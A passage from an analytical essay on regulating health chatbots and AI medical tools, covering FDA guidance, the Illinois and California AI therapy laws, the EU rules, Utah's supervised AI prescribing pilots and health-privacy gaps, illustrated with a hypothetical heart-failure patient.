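The wellness guidance could also discourage chatbots from directing people to the care they need. A wellness product may tell users that seeing a health professional could help, but it may not name a disease, call a result abnormal or prompt "specific clinical action". A chatbot could therefore say "You may find it helpful to speak to a professional", but probably not "Ring your heart failure nurse this morning", which is the reply Mr Novak needs. FDA wrote these conditions mainly for products that take bodily measurements,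 such as wristbands, so it is unclear how they apply to a conversation. A product that isn't a device doesn't have to meet them, but a cautious company might choose the vaguer sentence anyway.

Treatment suggestions come under separate guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on January 29 to replace a version only three weeks old. Decision support software escapes the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

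1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing that person's judgment.
4. The professional can check the basis for a recommendation instead of mainly relying on it.

The second product fails the third condition because it advises the patient, and FDA counts software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. If it instead gave Mr Novak's cardiologist a ranked list of options with reasons, it might be exempt. An official confirmed at a public briefing, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that software built on a language model can qualify for the exemption. It makes sense to treat the two audiences differently because a cardiologist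 is much more likely than a patient to spot a bad suggestion.

The exemption is much harder to get in an emergency, because FDA does not think the fourth condition can be met when the professional is unlikely to have time to check the software's reasoning. An AI surrogate that told an emergency doctor "He would refuse the tube" would therefore probably be a device. A doctor with minutes to decide would probably treat that prediction as a recommendation, although the maker could argue that the software only predicts a wish and does not recommend a treatment.

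The symptom checker is also a device. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that uses a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a professional. The new guidance leaves this older policy on mobile medical apps in place. It is debatable whether a free-flowing conversation counts as a checklist.

How FDA treats software that estimates prognosis also depends on who receives the estimate. One of FDA's examples is software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant. FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if a health professional reviews the estimate. A program that directly answered a patient who asked "How long do I have?" would not fit that example.

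Neither guidance document is binding, and both are fairly permissive. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that FDA issued them on January 6 without asking for public comment, which was unusual for changes of this size. The FDA commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

### What Illinois and California forbid

Some states have added rules that focus more on who is giving the advice than on whether the software is a device. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* became law in August 2025, and California's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026.

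| | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Offering the public therapy, including by AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Words in an AI product or its advertising that imply a licensed human is giving the advice |
| Whom it binds | Any person or company, with extra limits on how licensed therapists use AI | Anyone who develops or deploys the AI |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 per violation | Court orders, and existing penalties for false use of professional titles. Each use of a term is a separate violation |

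The Californian law concerns whether a chatbot is honest about what it is. A chatbot that tells Mr Novak "I'm an AI, and this sounds like fluid on your lungs" does not break it, but one that introduces itself as "Nurse Amy" probably does, even if it then asks only about his garden. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* lists cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline as ways to enforce the law.

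The Illinois law comes closer to banning what reflection aids do. Licensed therapists may not let AI engage in "therapeutic communication" with clients, which the law defines to include "understanding or reflecting their thoughts, emotions, or experiences" and offering empathy to someone in distress. The definition applies only in a clinical or professional setting, and only if the aim is to diagnose, treat or address a mental, emotional or behavioural concern. ED GOAL-AI is meant to record what matters to patients, so it probably falls outside the definition. But a hospital social worker who gave a patient the same tablet to ease her fear of dying might break the law. A physician who did so might not, because the law's definition of licensed professionals excludes physicians.

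Therapists also may not let AI detect emotions or mental states. It could therefore be illegal for a therapist to use a voice agent that listens for crying so that it doesn't talk over the patient.

A values interview that anyone can use online faces fewer legal obstacles, because the Illinois law exempts public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), from IDFPR, the state agency that enforces the law, presents the law as protecting both patients and the jobs of mental health professionals. The aim of protecting jobs is a reason to be sceptical of the ban's breadth, but it doesn't make the risk to patients any smaller.

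### Europe

The European Union also starts from the maker's stated purpose, but its Medical Device Regulation lists more purposes than the American definition. The European purposes include prediction and prognosis, so a program marketed to tell patients how long they may live is a device even if it does not diagnose a disease. Software intended for general purposes or for well-being is not a device, so the values interview probably falls outside the regulation.

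Rule 11 of the regulation classifies software that is a device by how much harm a wrong decision could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible decline. Makers can certify most class I products themselves, but an independent body has to assess products in class IIa and above.

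The symptom checker would be in at least class IIa. A literal reading of Rule 11 would put the interview with treatment suggestions in class III, the same class as pacemakers, because a patient who follows its advice to refuse a breathing tube may die. Regulators might settle on a lower class if a doctor always discussed the suggestion with the patient first.

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. It classes AI in a medical device that needs independent assessment as "high-risk", so the maker has to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties from August 2, 2027, but an amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would move the date to August 2, 2028. Since August 2, 2026, the Act has also required that people be able to tell they are talking to an AI, unless this is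 obvious. This requirement covers the values interview too.

### Utah's supervised prescribing

Utah lets some AI systems go beyond advice and handle prescriptions. Since 2024, its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to waive particular rules for a company for a limited time while the state collects data. In January 2026, it allowed an AI from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. On October 5, the state approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). State and federal law do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026), but Utah waived the requirements for the renewals and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

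Nolla's patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The AI may treat only mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’* (Lund, 2026) describes the three stages of supervision.

| Stage | What physicians do |
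|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

To move up a stage, the AI has to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve in writing. These requirements are meaningful but not very demanding. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be from about 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients had a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and with 500 patients it could be as high as 0.6%. The agreement rate may also overstate the AI's accuracy, because people tend to over-rely on suggestions from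 automated systems, a tendency FDA calls automation bias. The test would be stricter if physicians wrote their own prescriptions before seeing the AI's.

The last stage is the weakest. If 10 of 1,000 prescriptions in a month were wrong but nobody reported a side effect, a 10% sample would have about a 35% chance of missing all 10. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that such designs make human review occasional instead of continuous. Eric Bressman, a University of Pennsylvania physician quoted by Sunil, described the earlier renewal programme as "giving something that is not human a medical license". Bressman does not necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

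In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic programme. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was still approving every renewal. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months, but also no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential weaknesses.

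Utah can set stricter requirements where the risk is higher. A third pilot lets an AI from Legion Health renew prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy, the pilot requires more than 98% agreement over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. The AI must also transfer a patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts.

A blanket ban on diagnosis is simpler than Utah's approach and protects patients from untested systems, but it also keeps correct answers from them, and a chatbot can still break it, as ED GOAL-AI's lapse showed. Utah expects the AI to make mistakes and requires somebody to count them. Its approach could also help people who would otherwise go without treatment, since Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month.

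Only part of this supervision would work for conversations about dying. A doctor can hold a prescription for acne cream until the next morning, but nobody can hold each sentence of a live conversation for review, so a patient would hear a mistaken prognosis before any reviewer did. Physicians can also agree fairly easily on an acne cream, and a bad choice usually does little lasting harm. A hospital could still borrow the staging. Clinicians could approve every written summary before it enters the record, read every transcript from the first few hundred patients, and move to samples only if violations stayed below a preset limit.

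### Who protects the conversation

The Utah agreements also cover liability and privacy. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm. It also bars Nolla from selling or transferring users' data, except to listed parties such as pharmacies, auditors and anyone the patient names. Most Americans who talk to a chatbot about their health are not protected by such an agreement.

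The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), protects health information only when it is held by health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, or companies that handle patient data for them. If Mr Novak's hospital gives him a tablet and asks what he fears most, HIPAA protects his answer, whether the model runs on the hospital's own computers, as ED GOAL-AI's did, or on a contractor's. HIPAA generally doesn't protect the same words if he types them into an app he downloaded himself. If he connects his medical records to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA still protects the hospital's copy but usually not the chatbot company's.

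Other laws fill part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that break their own privacy promises, and some health apps have to tell users about data breaches. Some states add further protections. But much of a user's privacy still depends on the company's privacy policy, which the company can change. Many policies also allow a buyer of the business to take over the data.

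For example, Character.AI, where people talk with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy in October 2026 (Futurism, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026). In early December, the company announced that a buyer had won the platform with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). User data would move with the service, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

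A hospital's records can also change hands in a sale, but the buyer then has to follow HIPAA too. The difference matters for dying people because they won't be there to object. HIPAA protects a patient's records for 50 years after death, while an app's terms may not mention death. Mr Novak might be glad for his daughter to read what he said about the garden, but horrified if she read that he felt he was a burden to her. A planning tool should ask him who may read each part of the conversation after he dies, and delete any part he doesn't want to share.

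### When people use a product for something else

Judging products by their stated purpose works best when people use them for that purpose. Many people ask ChatGPT what is wrong with them, although OpenAI has said that its health feature is not for diagnosis. A small company that sells a symptom checker may therefore face more regulation than a far larger company whose general-purpose chatbot answers the same questions.

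Disclaimers are not a complete defence, because FDA looks at a product's user interface and functions as well as its labelling and advertising when deciding whether it is a wellness product. But a general-purpose chatbot may offer only an empty text box, and the medical purpose comes from what the user types. Courts can hold a company responsible, as the families and states suing OpenAI over suicides hope they will, but only after somebody has been harmed.

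A product can also function outside its intended purpose on its own, as ED GOAL-AI did, but one malfunction doesn't change its intended use. A chatbot built to interview patients about their values could therefore still count as a non-device even if it gave one in fifty a diagnosis, and its maker would not have to report that rate to FDA.

Regulators could instead test what products do. They could send each chatbot a few thousand messages like Mr Novak's, count the replies that diagnose, give a prognosis or recommend a treatment, and impose duties on any product above a set rate. One objection is that people also diagnose themselves with search engines and library books, which nobody regulates as medical devices. Companies might also respond by making their chatbots refuse all medical questions, which would hurt people who have nobody else to ask.

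A narrower rule would apply the test only to companies that invite medical use, for instance by asking users to connect their health records. It would cover OpenAI's health feature but not a general-purpose chatbot without such a feature, even if Mr Novak asked it the same question.
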